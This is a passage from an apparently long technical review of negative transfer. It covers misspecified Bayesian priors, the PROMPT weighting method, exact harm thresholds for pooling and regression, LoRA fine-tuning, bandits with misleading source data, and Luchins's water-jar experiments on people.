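Giving half of the prior to the truth therefore at least halves the misspecification. In the example with excellent nursing, if the learner gives equal probability to nursing effects of 0 and 5 points, Δ falls from 2 to 0.34 and the gain rises from −1.66 to −0.09 nats. This removes nearly all of the harm but leaves no benefit. An average of 10 fits "drug 5, nursing 5" as well as "drug 10, nursing 0", so the learner cannot choose between them. To learn anything about the drug, it needs more information about the effect of the nursing.

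### Why more source data can deepen the error

A large source eventually corrects a bad prior if its records contain information about ψ. If they do not, Sloman, Bharti and colleagues explain, the harm can grow as records accumulate. As the learner adjusts to the source, it predicts new source records better, so its overall misfit shrinks. Its misfit given θ* stays the same because it has learned nothing about ψ. The gain from the next record is the overall misfit minus the misfit given θ*, so it becomes more negative.

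This can happen quickly in the clinic example. Suppose individual patients vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that an average over 16 patients has the standard deviation of 2.5 used above. The real nursing effect is 5 points and the recorded average is exactly 10. The table shows the probability that each of three learners assigns to the true drug effect, starting from 50%.

| Learner's assumption about nursing | 16 patients | 64 patients | 256 patients |
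|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 12% | 0.03% | practically 0 |
| Varies separately for each patient, standard deviation 2.5 | 13% | 0.05% | practically 0 |
| Same for all patients, standard deviation 2.5 | 27% | 17% | 13% |

The third learner never falls below about 12%, however many patients it sees. It assumes that any nursing effect is shared by every record from a clinic, so a thousand patients from one clinic provide little more information about the drug than a hundred do. The second learner is just as uncertain about the nursing, but it assumes that care varies independently from patient to patient and so averages out. This uncertainty gives it almost no protection at a single clinic, where the nursing effect is shared and does not average out.

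This mistake is easy to make with pooled medical records that do not list the clinic. More records help if they come from many clinics and the learner is right about the average standard of nursing among them, but additional records from the same clinic only make the learner more confident.

### When the assumed link between tasks is wrong

A learner can also understand the source correctly but misapply that knowledge to the target. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2021) study this case in *A Bayesian Approach to (Online) Transfer Learning*. The source and target tasks each have their own parameter, with true values s and t. The learner has a joint prior ω over both parameters, and the conditional ω(t | s) expresses how it expects t to relate to s. The learner infers s from the source data, then uses ω(t | s) as its prior for the target.

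In the online version of the problem, target outcomes arrive one at a time and the learner predicts each before seeing it. Its score is the regret, which is its total loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the true target distribution. The loss for each prediction is minus the log of the probability that the learner gave to the actual outcome. For a single parameter, with plenty of source data and n target outcomes, where n is large, the regret is approximately

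½ ln(n / 2πe) + ½ ln I + ln( 1 / ω(t | s) ),

where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply an outcome distinguishes neighbouring values of t.

A target-only learner has the same regret except that its own prior density at t, written ω̂(t), replaces ω(t | s). The source therefore changes the regret by ln( ω̂(t) / ω(t | s) ). It helps if knowing s makes the learner give the true target value more probability density than it otherwise would, and harms if knowing s makes the learner give that value less. The shorter companion paper, *Online Transfer Learning* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2021), offers the harmful case as one way to interpret negative transfer. The negative transfer gap also uses a target-only learner as its baseline.

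Wu and colleagues illustrate the danger with two biased coins. The source coin lands heads 80% of the time and the target coin 60%, but the learner is certain that the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Once it has learned the source rate, it considers only target rates between 70% and 90%. It therefore gives the true rate a probability of zero, which no number of target tosses can raise, and its belief settles on 70%, the nearest rate it allows.

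The wrong assumption adds 0.023 nats of regret per toss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coins with rates of 60% and 70%. This regret keeps accumulating. After 1,000 tosses it is at least 23 nats, compared with about 2.7 for a target-only learner that began with every rate equally likely. In the clinic examples, records from the new clinic could eventually repair the damage, but no number of tosses can do so here because the learner has ruled out the true rate.

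The possible benefit is much smaller. Suppose the learner had instead assumed, correctly, that the rates differ by at most 30 points. That leaves target rates from 50% to 100%, which doubles the density at the truth and saves ln 2 = 0.69 nats. This saving does not grow with the number of tosses.

Given this imbalance, it makes sense never to rule anything out completely. The misled learner could keep 99% of its prior between 70% and 90% and spread the remaining 1% evenly over all rates. If its assumption is right, it loses less than 0.01 nats by doing this. If the assumption is wrong, as here, it loses a total of about 4.6 nats compared with the target-only learner, however much data it sees.

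Wu and colleagues also prove that if knowing s narrows the range of possible target values, and the true value lies inside that range, then the source helps under some prior. But choosing that prior requires knowing roughly where the true value is, which is usually what the learner is trying to find out.

The amount of source data matters more when the tasks share parameters exactly. Suppose each task has d parameters, of which j are common to both, and the learner has n target and m source records. After a batch of training, the extra loss on a new target outcome then shrinks roughly in line with

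(d − j)/n + j/max(n, m).

With 10 parameters (8 of them shared), 100 target records and 10,000 source records, this comes to about 0.02, compared with 0.10 without the source. The formula assumes that the learner knows which parameters are shared. A learner that wrongly treats a source-specific effect as shared rules out the truth, just as the learner with the coins did.

### PROMPT: replacing the prior with weights

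If a mistaken prior for source-specific effects causes the harm, one remedy is to do without that prior. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski propose a method that does this, called PROMPT, for a learner that has no outcomes from the target task and does not know which source records belong together. The learner does need what they call proxy information, which is indirect evidence about the target's own effect, such as an expert's opinion of the nursing at the new clinic or the hospital's level of funding.

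PROMPT has three steps:

1. The learner uses the proxy information to form a posterior for the target's own effect.
2. It calculates how likely each source record would be if the source clinic had the same nursing as the new one, and raises that likelihood to a power, the record's relevance weight.
3. It combines the results into a joint posterior for the drug and the new clinic's nursing, and uses that to predict outcomes at the new clinic.

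The weights work like the power prior from the first section, except that each record has its own weight. In effect, the learner treats all the records as if they came from the new clinic, then discounts those for which this assumption is implausible.

A good weight is high when the record would be likely at the new clinic given the drug's true effect. The learner does not know the true effect, so it averages over its prior for θ instead. To refine the weights, it can then calculate a posterior, recalculate the weights with that posterior in place of the prior, and repeat. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski do not establish when this process converges on good weights.

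The theory for PROMPT parallels the earlier theorem. It gives an upper bound on the weighted learner's information gain, and this bound falls as a new measure of misspecification rises. Misspecification is lower when the weights have higher fidelity, meaning that they rise and fall more strongly with each record's log-likelihood at θ*. The measure doesn't include the proxy's accuracy, so a poor proxy should harm predictions about the new clinic's nursing but not what the learner learns about the drug from the source, though the proof requires the proxy to be somewhat informative.

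This is again only an upper bound, and a low value can reflect caution as well as accuracy. For outcomes that are counts or categories, the measured misspecification is lowest when every weight is zero, in which case the learner isn't misled by the source because it learns nothing from it.

### How PROMPT did in tests

Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski simulated a regression with a true treatment effect of −1 and a confounder such as quality of care. They ran 50 simulations per condition, each with 100 data points. They used 75 points to estimate the treatment effect and 25 to create the proxy, a simulated expert who rated how typical an outcome would be of the target task. To raise the risk of negative transfer, they strengthened the correlation between the treatment and the confounder, which made their effects harder to tell apart.

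PROMPT was compared with an ordinary Bayesian learner that used the same source data. The two gained about the same amount of information when the correlation was absent or when the ordinary learner's prior covered all the source tasks well. When there was a risk of harm, PROMPT generally gained more, and it kept its advantage when some of the expert's ratings were corrupted.

These results support the theory, but the design favoured PROMPT because the source tasks either resembled the target or had effects that the ordinary learner's prior already covered well. The source tasks that misled the ordinary learner were therefore the same ones that deserved heavy weight in PROMPT. The simulation did not include harder cases like the clinic example, where the old clinic's nursing differs from both what the learner expects and what the new clinic provides. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski also plotted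 the difference between the two learners' gains, which does not show whether PROMPT's own gain was above zero.

In a second simulation, with Gaussian process regression, PROMPT's advantage over the ordinary learner grew with the amount of source data. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski suggest that this is because neither learner can gain much when data are scarce. The extra source data may also have increased the ordinary learner's error, but the amount of proxy information grew at the same time, so the simulation doesn't separate the two effects.

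PROMPT predicted better than the ordinary learner in most of the 24 smoking-cessation studies, even though only the ordinary learner knew which records came from the same study. However, the two learners also used different models, which weakens the evidence that PROMPT's weights improved its predictions. The ordinary learner estimated a separate effect for each study, while PROMPT used a single baseline for all of them. PROMPT's advantage shrank when the proxy information was more precise, because the ordinary learner's predictions improved and PROMPT's barely changed. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski attribute much of this surprising result to the difference in models.

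The weights may have had almost no effect in this test. The published formula divides the probability of one record by the probability of all the records together, multiplies by the number of records, and passes the result through a function that levels off at 1. The joint probability of many counts is never larger than the probability of one of them, so the ratio is at least 1 and every weight is almost 1. Unless the code used a different scaling, PROMPT's advantage here came from its simpler model.

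The proxy was also artificial. The researchers created it by adding noise to an estimate of the target study's own effect, and that estimate used data from all 24 studies, including the target. Both learners received the proxy, so it favoured neither, but a hospital would not have such information in advance.

### The weights can mislead too

PROMPT needs accurate weights instead of the good prior for source-specific effects that an ordinary Bayesian learner needs. Sloman, Martinelli and Kaski acknowledge this and advise practitioners to choose whichever of the two they can specify with more confidence.

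They describe one case in which the weights fail. Suppose better hospitals increase a treatment's advantage over a placebo at nearly every possible treatment strength, but reduce it when the treatment is extremely strong. If the real treatment is extremely strong, averaging over the prior gets the direction of hospital quality's effect wrong, and the learner gives the most weight to the least relevant records.

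The weights can fail in a much simpler case. Suppose the learner knows that the new clinic's nursing contributes nothing, and has average results from two old clinics, one of 5 points and one of 10. The drug's true effect is 5, but the learner starts with a probability of 40% on 5 and 60% on 10. If it counted both averages fully, they would cancel out and it would stay at 40%. With PROMPT's weights, scaled so that a perfect match counts as 1, the average of 10 gets a weight of 0.65 and the average of 5 gets 0.48, because the learner starts out favoring 10. Its probability for the true effect falls to 32%. Three rounds of refinement lower it to 21%, because each round calculates the weights from a belief that is further from the truth.

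A learner that started at 60% would have moved towards the truth by the same process. The refinement strengthens whatever the learner already favours unless the records are clear enough to outweigh it, and the weights do not show which of these is happening.

### Priors from causal structure and expert judgement

Mäkinen, Loría and Kaski (2026), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings*, keep the prior but try to centre it better. Their method is a form of meta-learning, in which a learner trains on many source tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In the standard Bayesian version, the prior for every task's parameters has the same centre, θ, which here is an overall average rather than an effect that all tasks share exactly. If the new task is unlike the source tasks, that centre may pull the learner's estimates in the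 wrong direction.

They illustrate the problem with diabetes. Type 1 and type 2 share many symptoms, but in type 1 the body fails to produce insulin and in type 2 it fails to respond to it. A model that judges similarity by symptoms could carry over the wrong lessons from one disease to the other. Each task therefore gets a short list of numbers, z, that summarises its causes, and the prior for its parameters becomes

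N(θ + Wz, σ²),

where W is a matrix, learned from the source tasks, that converts causes into a shift of the centre. Tasks with similar causes then start from similar priors. If W is zero, the method reduces to the standard one. The values of z for the source tasks come from methods that estimate causal effects, including one that uses genetic variation as a natural experiment.

A new task has no z, and privacy rules often prevent researchers from combining its data with the source data to calculate one. Instead, an expert judges which source tasks the new one resembles more closely in its causes. The expert sees no data from the tasks and may make mistakes, so the learner treats the answers as noisy evidence about z. Doctors already make similar comparisons when they diagnose patients, so it is plausible to ask them for these judgments.

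Like Wu and colleagues, Mäkinen and colleagues attribute negative transfer to a mismatch between the prior and the target task. Their method shifts the prior, which reduces harm if the prior moves closer to the target's true parameters. Suppose the true value of a target parameter is 3, the prior's common centre is 0 and σ is 1. Moving the centre to 2 raises the prior's log density at the true value by 4 nats. If the expert misjudges the disease and the centre moves to −2 instead, the log density falls by 8 nats.

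The shift goes the right way only if tasks with similar causes also produce similar predictions, as Mäkinen and colleagues assume. This assumption is reasonable for many diseases, but it can fail if z omits an important cause. They report less negative transfer than with alternative methods, both in simulations and in predicting across diseases from a large medical dataset.

The method also gives the prior the same width σ around its centre for every task. Once the learner has settled on a value of z, its prior is therefore as confident for a disease unlike any it has seen as for a familiar one.

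## Theory: exact thresholds at which source data begin to harm

In a few simple models, we can calculate exactly how different two tasks must be before source data do harm. The simplest is estimating an average from two samples.

### Pooling two samples

Suppose a doctor wants to estimate the average fall in blood pressure at a new clinic, and has n records from there and m from an old clinic. Individual results have standard deviation σ at both clinics, but the true averages differ by δ. The doctor can average the new records alone or pool all n + m.

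The new records alone give an estimate with an expected squared error of σ²/n. Pooling lowers the random error to σ²/(n + m), but it also pulls the estimate towards the old clinic's average by mδ/(n + m). The expected squared error of the pooled estimate is therefore

σ²/(n + m) + m²δ²/(n + m)².

Pooling does harm when the squared bias, which is the second term, exceeds the saving in random error. That saving is σ²/n − σ²/(n + m), or σ²m/(n(n + m)). Dividing both by m²/(n + m)² gives the condition for harm:

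δ² > σ²(1/n + 1/m).

With σ = 1, pooling 10 new records with 90 old ones helps only if the clinics differ by less than 0.33. With 100 new records and 900 old ones, the limit falls to 0.105. Old records make up 90% of the pool in both cases, so a given difference between the clinics causes the same bias, but the larger samples leave much less random error for pooling to remove.

The more target data there are, therefore, the less a source can differ from the target before it does harm. If the doctor keeps the same 90 old records and collects 100 new ones, the limit falls to 0.145. Including records from an old clinic that differs by 0.2 helps when there are 10 new records but does harm when there are 100. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs, where the source data helped when few target images had labels and hurt when half of them did.

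Whether pooling helps also depends on the number of old records. With 10 new records, pooling helps with any number of old records if the difference is below 0.316, and even one old record does harm if the difference is above 1.05. Between these values, pooling helps only if there are few enough old records. At a difference of 0.5, 6 old records help slightly and 7 do harm.

The right-hand side of the condition is also the variance of the difference between the two sample averages, so harm begins when the true difference exceeds one standard error of that difference. A conventional significance test at the 5% level detects a true difference of that size only about 17% of the time. The lack of a significant difference between two clinics is therefore a poor reason to pool their records.

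These limits apply only to plain pooling. The doctor could instead take a weighted average of the two clinics' results, giving the old clinic a weight of

(σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/m + δ²).

With the best weight, the expected error is always lower than with the new records alone. For 10 new records, 90 old records and a difference of δ = 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.10 without the old records, 0.21 with plain pooling and 0.07 with the best weight. But the best weight depends on δ, which the doctor doesn't know.

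### Three regimes in linear regression

In *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend this analysis to linear regression, where each outcome is a weighted sum of p features plus noise with standard deviation σ. They fit one set of weights, called coefficients, to the pooled data and compare the result with a fit to the target data alone by ordinary least squares, the standard method. They measure excess risk, the squared prediction error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable.

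In their main example, each task's coefficients are a shared set of values plus random deviations specific to that task. The parameter μ describes the typical size of those deviations, so that the squared distance between the coefficients of two tasks averages 2μ². For uncorrelated features with variance 1, there are three regimes:

- If μ² ≤ σ²p / (2(n − p)), a source of any size helps.
- If μ² is between the two thresholds, the source helps only while m is below a certain limit.
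- If μ² ≥ σ²n / (2(n − p)), a source of any size does harm.

With 100 features, 300 target samples and σ = 0.5, the excess risk without the source is 0.125. The source always helps when μ is at most 0.25 and always harms when μ is about 0.43 or higher. The table, calculated from Yang and colleagues' formula, gives results for several values of μ.

| μ | Best number of source samples | Excess risk at that number | Source does harm beyond |
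|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 700 | 0.069 | never |
| 0.30 | about 200 | 0.102 | 836 samples |
| 0.35 | about 120 | 0.114 | 319 samples |
| 0.40 | about 60 | 0.122 | 124 samples |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.125 | any number |

As in the clinic example, source data always reduce the variance of the estimate and always add bias. The first few hundred samples remove a lot of variance, while later ones mostly add bias. Even at μ = 0.2, where using source data is never worse than using none, the excess risk rises from 0.069 to 0.08 as the number of source samples grows without limit.

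The first threshold is the point at which the source's true coefficients would predict the target exactly as well as the target-only learner does. With unlimited source data, the pooled estimate converges to those coefficients, and its excess risk on the target equals the squared distance between the tasks, 2μ². The target-only learner's excess risk is σ²p/(n − p). A source of any size is therefore safe if 2μ² is no larger than σ²p/(n − p). As the target-only learner improves, fewer sources meet this condition. Increasing the number of target samples from 300 to 1,100 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to 0.11.

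Differences in the features alone cannot cause harm in this model. If the coefficients are the same in both tasks, pooling always beats the target-only learner, however differently the features are distributed. A mismatch can even increase the benefit when the source is smaller than the target, because the source may vary most in directions where the target data vary little. When the source is larger, the same kind of mismatch reduces the benefit. (Yang and colleagues hold the overall spread of the features fixed in this comparison.)

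Harm also depends on forcing the two tasks to share coefficients. An earlier version of the work, *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), describes the learner as a small linear network with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer is one unit wide, the tasks must use the same coefficients up to a scaling factor. With two or more units, the network can fit each task separately, so the source neither helps nor harms.

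### Adding source data gradually

In the middle regime, the error falls and then rises as the source grows. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest adding source data in stages:

1. Divide the source training data at random into batches.
2. Add one batch to the target training data and train the network for a fixed number of passes.
3. Measure accuracy on target data set aside for validation.
4. Stop if accuracy has fallen since the previous stage or has reached a chosen level. Otherwise, add another batch and repeat.

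At μ = 0.3 in the table, this process would ideally stop near 200 source samples. The learner doesn't need to know μ, but it needs enough validation data to detect a small change. The best source size lowers the excess risk by only 0.023, while noise alone contributes 0.25 to the squared prediction error, so chance variation in a small validation set could easily make the process stop too early or too late.

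Yang and colleagues tried the procedure on 15 pairs of text classification tasks, where it reached the same accuracy as ordinary training on all the data with 30% to 35% of the computation. However, they set the chosen level to the accuracy of a model trained on the target alone, so the procedure could stop as soon as it matched that model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure reduces computation but provides little evidence of how well it prevents harm.

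The 2025 version shows theoretically that when the tasks differ a lot, pooling the target data with a suitably reduced amount of source data achieves the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant factor. Choosing that amount again requires some knowledge of how much the tasks differ.

### Comparing transfer with a better target-only learner

Ordinary least squares is a weak baseline when there are few samples per feature. A common improvement is ridge regression, which pulls the estimated coefficients towards zero to reduce random error. In *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021) compare ridge regression with a form of transfer that pulls the target coefficients towards those estimated for the source. They tune the strength of the pull in both methods.

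With the best tuning, their transfer method always beats ordinary least squares when there are more target samples than features, because a weak enough pull removes more variance than it adds bias. Against ridge regression it can lose. In their basic model, the winner is the method whose starting point is closer to the target's true coefficients. Transfer wins if

(squared distance between tasks) + (estimation error in the source) < (squared length of the target coefficients),

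where each quantity is an average.

The second term can determine whether transfer helps. Suppose there are 100 features, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the target coefficients have an average squared length of 1. With 300 source samples, the estimation error is 0.13, so transfer helps if the squared distance is below 0.87. With 110 source samples, the estimation error is 2.8, and transfer hurts even if the two tasks are identical, because the learner relies on a least squares estimate, which is very inaccurate when samples barely outnumber features.

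### The similarity threshold for perceptrons

Pooling requires the source data, but engineers often have only a trained source model. They may copy some of its weights and keep them fixed. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) analyses this method for a perceptron, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a function φ. The similarity ρ of two tasks is the cosine of the angle between their true weight vectors, so ρ = 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and ρ = 0 means the tasks are unrelated.

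For regression with squared error and no pull towards zero, copying helps only if ρ exceeds

ρ_c = 1 − K × ( 1/(α_t − 1) − 1/(α_s − 1) ).

Here α_t and α_s are the numbers of target and source samples per weight, both above 1. K depends on φ and is larger when a straight line fits φ less well. If φ replaces negative values with zero, as in many neural networks, K is 0.5. With 2 target and 4 source samples per weight, the threshold is then 0.67. Increasing only the target samples, to 3 per weight, raises it to 0.92, while increasing only the source samples, to 10 per weight, lowers it from 0.67 to 0.56.

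If the target has more data than the source, the threshold is above 1, so copying never helps. This sounds stricter than the results for pooling, where a small source can help a learner with plenty of target data. The results differ because the best fraction of weights to copy in this model is either none or all, and a learner that copies every weight makes no use of its target data. The choice is therefore between a model trained only on the source and one trained only on the target, and when the tasks are identical, the model trained on more data performs better.

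Dhifallah and Lu also study a softer method, which penalises differences between the target and source weights. In their simulations, it did better than copying when the tasks were moderately similar, but copying everything was best when they were nearly identical. For other error measures, they had to find the threshold numerically, but the sudden switch from copying nothing to copying everything remained.

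### Similar inputs with different answers

A single similarity score can hide whether two tasks share features, rules for turning features into answers, or both. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) gives an example with handwritten digits. The first task is to tell odd digits from even ones, and the second is to tell digits up to 4 from larger ones. Both tasks can use the same visual features, but they need different rules. A network that reused its first rule, treating "even" as "up to 4", would be right for only 6 of the 10 digits.

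Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separates the two kinds of similarity in a linear network. Hidden causes produce both the inputs and the correct outputs. The input similarity a is the correlation between the two tasks in how causes produce inputs, and the output similarity b is the corresponding correlation for outputs. Both range from 0 to 1. Hiratani trains the network fully on the first task and then measures its error on the second before any training on it. Compared with an untrained network, the error falls by

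a(2b − a).

The formula follows from how the trained network responds to the new inputs. An untrained network outputs roughly zero and has an error of 1. After training on the source data, the network's outputs have a mean square of a², and their correlation with the correct outputs contributes −2ab to the error, so the new error is 1 + a² − 2ab.

Transfer is therefore negative when input similarity (a) is more than twice output similarity (b). With identical inputs and unrelated outputs (a = 1, b = 0), the error doubles from 1 to 2, because the network responds strongly to familiar inputs with outputs that are wrong for the new task. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the error still rises to 1.2, even though both similarities are positive. Swapping the two values (a = 0.4, b = 1) reduces the error to 0.36. Unfamiliar inputs produce weak responses, which limits both the benefit and the harm of transfer.

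One remedy is to weaken the response by switching off a random share of the inputs for each task. In the case with a = 1 and b = 0.4, using only 40% of the inputs lowers the error from 1.2 to 0.84. Choosing that share requires knowing both similarities.

The formula compares the network with an untrained one, so it describes only a worse start on the target task. In Hiratani's model, a network that then trains on unlimited target data reaches zero error whatever it learned before. The formula therefore doesn't show that learning the source task worsens final performance or lengthens training.

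### When stronger pre-training slows fine-tuning

A good start can also come with slow learning. *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier, 2026) shows this for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes large models efficiently by freezing the pretrained weights and training only a small correction to them.

In the model, the correct output depends on a single direction in the space of inputs. The pretrained weights already point in that direction, but their length s is between 0 and 1, when it should be 1. A larger s represents stronger pretraining. Training adds a correction to these weights. The correction starts out tiny and points in a random direction, so there is a search phase in which it turns toward the right direction before the remaining error falls quickly.

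For a linear model, the length of the search phase is proportional to

τ(s) = ( 1 + √(1 + 4(1 − s)²) ) / ( 2(1 − s)² ).

This is 4.8 at s = 0.5 and 101 at s = 0.9, so the more strongly pretrained model takes about 21 times as long. The training signal that turns the correction towards the right direction is proportional to 1 − s, the part of the answer still missing, so it is weak when s is close to 1. Each training step in this model uses a new example, so a longer search also requires more target data.

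Whether this counts as harm depends on the accuracy the user needs. The model with s = 0.9 starts with a squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.25 at s = 0.5. The model with weaker pre-training later overtakes it, and both eventually reach the same solution. A user who would accept an error of 0.01 is better off with the stronger pre-training, while a user who needs a much smaller error may reach it sooner with the weaker one.

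The search can also fail altogether. When certain curved functions, such as z³ − 3z, replace the linear one, the linearised theory predicts that at some intermediate values of s the correction never leaves the search phase. Near one of these values, Nwemadji and colleagues got the model to learn by training it first on the squares of the correct outputs and then on the outputs themselves.

They also found that later checkpoints of a small image model could have higher source accuracy but lower target accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning. This fits the theory, but the source and target tasks differed more than they do in the theory, so the slow search may not be the cause.

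### When a wrong source stops the learner from collecting better data

In a bandit problem, unlike the settings discussed so far, the learner's beliefs affect which target data it collects. It repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a reward only for the one it picked. Its regret is the expected reward it loses compared with always picking the best arm. A good algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because it tries inferior arms less and less often.

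Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, study a learner that starts with records from a related problem. Their example is a farmer who chooses between fertilisers using yields from another plot. The learner assumes that the average reward of each arm (here, each fertiliser) on the old plot is within a margin L of its average on the new one. For each arm, it calculates the highest average reward that is plausible given both its own trials and the old records, allowing for the margin. It then picks the arm with the highest value.

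The outcome depends mainly on how much the old records underrate the best arm. Suppose the best arm has a true average of 0.6, the second-best has 0.5, and L is 0.05.

| Average of the best arm in the source | After adding L | Regime | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.63 | Well specified: above 0.6 | Logarithmic regret, no worse to first order than without the source |
| 0.49 | 0.54 | Mildly wrong: between 0.5 and 0.6 | Logarithmic regret, but possibly larger |
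| 0.40 | 0.45 | Severely wrong: below 0.5 | None |

Prevost and colleagues simulated these cases for 100,000 rounds with 500 source records per arm, and compared the learner with KL-UCB, a standard algorithm that uses no source data. In the severe case, the learner picked the second-best arm in almost every round and its regret grew linearly. The old records made the best arm look worse than the second-best, so the learner rarely tried it and collected little evidence to correct the mistake. In the mildly wrong case, regret was lower than without the source, because accurate records about the second-best arm helped the learner rule it out.

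A learner given a fixed number of misleading records eventually returns to the best arm, because the algorithm's tendency to retry neglected arms keeps growing. But it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the number of misleading records roughly squares the number of rounds before the learner returns. That delay could be too long to be practical.

The severe case did much less damage when another bandit algorithm had collected the source data. That algorithm had gotten poor results from the arm in question and stopped trying it, so the data contained few misleading records.

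Overrating the best arm does not break the guarantee, because the learner will try that arm and see how well it does. A farmer moving from rich soil to poor soil, where every fertiliser does worse than before, could therefore set L to zero. But a learner that has no idea how large the difference might be cannot gain anything from the source to first order. To be safe in every case, it would need a margin of 1, the full range of possible rewards, and with that margin the old records could never rule out an arm.

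### Why upper bounds on error cannot prove harm

Much of the older theory of transfer consists of upper bounds on the target error that grow with the distance between the tasks. A bound below the target-only learner's error guarantees that the source data help, but a bound above it doesn't show whether they help or harm, because the real error may be much smaller than the bound.

In the clinic example, with 10 new records, 90 old ones, σ = 1 and a difference of 0.3, pooling lowers the expected squared error from 0.100 to 0.083. Proofs of upper bounds often replace the square of a sum with twice the sum of the squares, which here gives a bound of 0.166. That bound is correct, but anyone who compared it with the target-only error of 0.100 would wrongly conclude that pooling does harm.

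To prove harm, one has to show that the error with the source is at least some amount, and that this amount is more than the target-only learner's error. Yang and colleagues do this by calculating the limit of each error exactly as the numbers of features and samples grow in proportion. The limits turn out to be accurate with as few as 50 to 100 features. (The theorem of Sloman, Bharti and colleagues for Bayesian learners can prove harm because it puts an upper limit on the gain, not on the error.)

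### What the simplified models leave out

Like the bound on epistemic error, these thresholds depend on quantities that a practitioner rarely knows, such as the distance between the tasks' true coefficients. Each threshold also applies to only one method. Zhang and Li calculate the best weights for combining several sources in ridge regression. They report lower errors than either pooling the data or using ridge regression on the target data alone, both in simulations and in predictions from medical data.

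Yang and colleagues' regression results require more target samples than features, but large neural networks usually have far more weights than target examples. The exact formula for the bias also assumes normally distributed features, and extending it to tasks that differ arbitrarily in both features and coefficients remains an open problem.

Perhaps the largest omission in most of these models is feature learning. They take the features as given, while a deep network learns its own. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) argue in *Features are fate* that transfer succeeds when the features learned from the source can represent the target well. If so, two tasks with very different coefficients could still be a good match, provided that the network relearns its final layer.

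## Experiments on people

Researchers can reset a simulated learner, but people bring what they have already learned to every experiment. Psychologists therefore compare two groups on a target task, one that first practised a source task and one that did not. The group without that practice is the closest human equivalent of a learner trained only on the target task.

### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1942. People had to work out how to measure a given amount of water using three jars, A, B and C, of known sizes. *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a study of students at one Japanese university, lists the original problems. In the first practice problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The intended solution is to fill B, then fill A once and C twice from it: 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The same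 method, B − A − 2C, solves the next four practice problems.

Two test problems follow. In the first, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the goal is 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does 23 − 3. After the second test problem, participants get an "extinction" problem, intended to break the habit, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a goal of 25. The practised method gives 42, and only the short method, 28 − 3, works. Two more test problems show whether the habit survives.

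Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports that after practice, college freshmen in one of Luchins's studies used the long method for 77% of their solutions to the first two test problems. Chance (1973), in *Increasing Resistance to the Negative Effects of Set*, reports that people who skipped the practice nearly always used the short method and almost always solved the extinction problem.

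Using the long method on a test problem is only mildly harmful, because the answer is still correct. Shulman pointed out that a practised person can apply the method in a few seconds and might well take longer to look for a shortcut. The extinction problem is a better test because the old method gives a wrong answer.

In *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) varied the amount of practice. They randomly assigned 81 undergraduates who had not heard of the problems before to six groups. The group sizes in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

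| Practice problems | People | Used the short method on both of the first two test problems | Solved the extinction problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 9 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 11 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 16 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 14 | 7% | 43% |

On the extinction problem, 57% of the people given 40 practice problems failed, compared with 5% of those given none, a negative transfer gap of 52 points. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Tiredness probably doesn't explain much of it either, since the people given 40 practice problems got 98% of them right and were fastest by the end.

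Crooks and McNeil conclude that Luchins was wrong to say, without systematic evidence, that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. I think their evidence is strong for the extinction problem and weak for the two test problems before it. On those two, most of the fall in use of the short method came with the first practice problem, and their statistical model included the group with no practice, which Luchins's claim did not cover. Among people who practised, 5 of the 20 with one or five problems used the short method both times, compared with 3 of the 40 with more. On the extinction problem, 29 of the 30 people with up to ten practice problems succeeded, compared with 18 of the 30 with twenty or forty.

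### Why people miss the better method

People who stick to the old method are often trying to find another. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes recordings of people thinking aloud as they search for an alternative. They keep starting with the wrong element of the problem. Eye tracking also suggests that people who never switch keep their attention on the elements the old method uses.

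Chess players show the same effect with knowledge they acquired long before the experiment. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes positions that players could win either with a well-known sequence, the smothered mate, or with a less familiar one that took only three moves. Most players missed the shorter win, though they said they had looked for one.

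A person who begins every attempt with the familiar method seldom sees evidence for a better one, like the bandit learner misled by old records. The extinction problem provides that evidence because the old method fails on it. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, 24 of the 81 people used the short method on both test problems before the extinction problem, and at least 44 used it on both test problems afterward.

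Other ways of breaking the habit had mixed results. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", over half used the simplest solution to the remaining problems. But in a 1950 passage reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote that most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had failed. They also gave people real jars and liquid, though Shulman says this did little good.

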